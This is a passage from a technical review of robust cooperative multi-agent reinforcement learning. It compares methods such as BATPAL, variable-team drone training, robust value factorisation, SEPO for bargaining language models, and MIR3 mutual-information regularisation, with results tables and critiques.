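| StarCraft, ten units | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

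The foraging row supports the complaint that protection reduces performance, but the rescaling exaggerates the loss because the original rewards only ranged from 0.40 to 0.74. EIR's 0.59 corresponds to a reward of about 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the ordinary team. Worst-case training caused almost no loss in the StarCraft battles, and Li and colleagues had found none in a different foraging game, so the loss depends heavily on the task.

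BATPAL did not win every comparison. In the five-unit battle, it won 66% of games against its own mildest adversary, while the partial-control method of Liu and colleagues won 84%. All the teams also appear to have faced the same ten attackers, so the results don't establish how BATPAL would do against a new adversary trained to beat it. That kind of test revealed the weaknesses of earlier defences.

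BATPAL won 72% of five-unit battles under attack when it inferred the attack's severity and victim, but only 33% without that inference. It won 34% when given the true severity and victim instead of its estimate. Kazari and Dán explain that severity doesn't capture what kind of attack the team is facing, so a correct label is little help against a new kind. The estimate changes with the attacker's behaviour, which may be why it worked better.

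BATPAL reduces the reward lost to protection but not the computation required, since it trains four adversaries instead of one (though it updates only one of them at each step). Several other methods don't use a trained adversary. Their tests range from partners that disappear to partners that do as much harm as they can.

### Partners that disappear

Preparing agents for a partner that permanently stops working may require neither an adversary nor practice with failures. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026), de Souza Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler trained teams of one to eight simulated drones to collect data from up to 36 ground sensors. Team size varied between episodes, and the drones' network could accept any number of teammates. The researchers used small teams more often because each step with a large team produces more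 experience to learn from.

In the tests, drones could fail permanently mid-mission. A policy trained without failures completed 99.60% of missions when no drone failed and 99.66% when each drone had a 0.2% chance of failing at every step. Adding failures to training brought no consistent benefit, and missions took slightly longer.

The comparison with a fixed team size is more informative. Both policies started with five drones, and the researchers gradually raised the chance of drone failure to 100%, which leaves only one drone after the first step. The policy trained only with five drones failed more missions as that chance rose, while the one trained with varying team sizes kept a high success rate.

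These results come from one training run per condition. The task also suits the method, because one drone can finish the job alone and the others detect immediately when a teammate is gone. De Souza Lamenza and colleagues did not test drones that partly fail, and a hostile drone could do more harm by staying in the air and misleading the rest.

### Changes in the environment

In *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026) prepare teams for environments that differ from the simulator. In value factorisation methods such as QMIX, each agent picks the action it values most, and training shapes these values so that the separate choices form the team's best joint action. If each agent prepares for the environment that would be worst for itself, the choices may no longer form the best joint action, because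 different agents may prepare for different environments. Qu and colleagues instead have every agent prepare for the one environment that is worst for the team.

Their simplest version assumes that, with probability ρ, the environment may do anything at each step. They also assume that the worst outcome is a failed state worth nothing, so no adversary has to search for it. The values learn toward

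**r + γ(1 − ρ) × Q(next state)**

where Q is the team's estimated return from its best joint action. This is the same as ordinary training with a smaller discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, for example, the team discounts future rewards by 0.891 per step. A second version limits how much probability can shift between possible next states.

Qu and colleagues trained teams to control the heating and cooling of a building, then tested them in another climate and season. The table gives normalised returns for three ways of combining the agents' values.

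| Training | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.654 |
| Robust, simplest version | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.682 |
| Robust, limited shifts | 0.627 | 0.520 | 0.733 |

In several cases, robust training also improved results in the original environment, possibly because it reduced errors that come from agents acting separately on partial information. But in a StarCraft battle with noise added to the enemies' observed positions, the win rate first rose as ρ increased, then fell as the team became too cautious.

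None of these tests included a partner that deviated. In theory, a partner that deviates with probability ρ is one kind of change in the environment. But the simplest version discounts soup in a shared pot as much as equally distant soup in a private one, so it gives a cook no reason to avoid relying on its partner.

### Scripted exploiters

Developers can also write hostile partners by hand. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, did this for language models that bargain, bid and play cards. Their method, SEPO, maximises

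**payoff − λₑ × exploitability − λ_c × collusion − λₓ × harm to others**

where the weights vary by game. Exploitability is the average extra payoff that scripted opponents get from the agent, compared with a fair result. One script always defects, for example, and another bids aggressively. Each model first learned from examples of expert play and then trained with SEPO. The table gives exploitability, with lower values better. The scales differ between games.

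| Game and model | Original model | After examples | After SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, Gemma 4 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Kuhn poker, Qwen 3.5 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0 at step 75, 0.85 at the end |
| Several-issue negotiation, Gemma 4 | 0.06 | 6.03 | 0.14 |
| Single-issue negotiation, Qwen 3.5 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Qwen 3.5 | 5.00 | 3.13 | 1.25 |
| Auction, Qwen 3.5 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

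The examples sometimes made the models far too accommodating, especially when Gemma 4 negotiated over several issues. SEPO largely corrected this, and Gemma's payoff rose from 6.04 to 10.93, so protection didn't reduce its reward there. But in the auction, Qwen was still easier to exploit after SEPO than the original model. For Gemma in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the paper's text and table give different figures, but SEPO didn't make it less exploitable than the original by either figure. The Qwen poker player became exploitable again late in training, so a developer who kept only the final version would have a model worse than the original.

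It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the penalties. SEPO reinforces a choice when its result beats the average for a group of parallel games. Arumugam and colleagues point out that a penalty shared by the whole group lowers every result and the average equally, so it has no effect. They write that they avoid this by computing exploitability separately for each game, but the printed algorithm subtracts one shared penalty from every game's result, so the penalty cancels out. If the code follows the printed version, the gains came from the payoff alone.

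An exploitability of zero means only that the scripted opponents gained nothing. In *Learning to Contest*, a newly trained free-rider took about a third of the resource from teams that had prepared for a scripted one. Kuhn poker is small enough that the best possible opponent can be calculated exactly, which would have been a stronger check.

### What careful tuning achieves

Some protection may come from ordinary training with better settings. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments with robot hands, drones, traffic lights and electricity grids. They distinguish robustness, the return a team earns during a disturbance, from resilience, the return it earns starting from the disturbed state after the disturbance stops. Resilience resembles the recovery that one-step power depends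 on, where everyone goes back to normal after a single bad action.

The tests covered 13 disturbances: six to observations, six to actions and one to the environment. The disturbances to actions included learned attacks, but the attacker controlled either a single agent only 20% of the time or all agents only 10% of the time. No test included a partner that was hostile throughout.

Under mild disturbances, the teams that cooperated best also tended to be the most robust and resilient, so there was little sign of a trade-off. This relationship weakened as disturbances became more severe. Robustness to one kind of disturbance did not reliably predict robustness to another. A team that handled disturbed actions could fail with disturbed observations, and one that coped with small disturbances to every agent could fail when a single agent was badly disturbed.

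Choosing the best settings for each task raised normal performance by an average of 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. Letting the critic learn faster than the policy helped, as did saving the best version of a team instead of the last. Some common practices made things worse, including giving all agents the same network. Li and colleagues suggest that a shared policy is more vulnerable when other agents are disturbed, and that it keeps agents with different jobs from specialising.

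The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the study chose the best settings using the same measures it used to report the improvement. Tuning for robustness also requires measuring it, and some of the disturbances in this study were trained attacks. The study therefore still used trained adversaries to choose settings, even though the teams never trained with them.

### Reacting less to partners

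Of the methods that train without an adversary, MIR3, from *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, faced the hardest test. It changes the team's reward to

**r − λ × I(H; A)**

where I(H; A) is the mutual information between the agents' histories and their actions. It measures how much agents change their behaviour in response to what has happened. For a cook who always uses the left pot, it is zero. If a cook copies whichever pot the partner used last, and the partner uses each equally often, it is one bit. The penalty discourages agents from reacting to their partners unless this earns enough reward to be worthwhile, so a misbehaving partner has less influence over them.

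In the tests described earlier, on six StarCraft tasks, MIR3 teams did better against newly trained adversaries than teams trained with the older defences, and cooperated as well as ordinary teams when there was no attack. Under attack, MIR3 teams kept concentrating their fire on one enemy at a time, while soldiers in ordinary teams often followed the adversary's soldier and got killed. MIR3 teams also did best in tests with two adversaries.

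The method then controlled ten small real robots that had to gather in one place, and it earned 14% more reward than the best alternative. The adversary in that test had learned in simulation, so it may not have found the worst attack on the real robots.

MIR3 also adds little training time. In the simulated robot task, a unit of training took 0.63 seconds, compared with 0.61 for the unprotected method and 1.57 to 2.82 for the other defences. But the penalty's weight, λ, needs to be set carefully. In one StarCraft task, λ = 0.0005 worked best, and at higher values the agents could no longer use what they had observed, so performance collapsed both with and without an attack.

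MIR3 discourages an agent from changing its behaviour in response to what it observes, but the type-inferring methods need the agent to do so when it identifies a hostile partner. MIR3 therefore suits cases where a bad partner harms the others by misleading them. It helps less when the agent depends on the partner's work or has to change its plan to stay safe.

The theory behind MIR3 has a related weakness. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the penalised reward is a lower bound on their real objective, which is the normal return plus the worst-case return. But maximising a lower bound doesn't always maximise the objective. In a single round of Attack-Defense, the agent has no history to react to, so the penalty is zero and MIR3 picks X for its higher normal return, which leaves the agent fully exposed. The real objective is higher for Y (2 + 2 = 4) than for X (3 + 0 =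 3).
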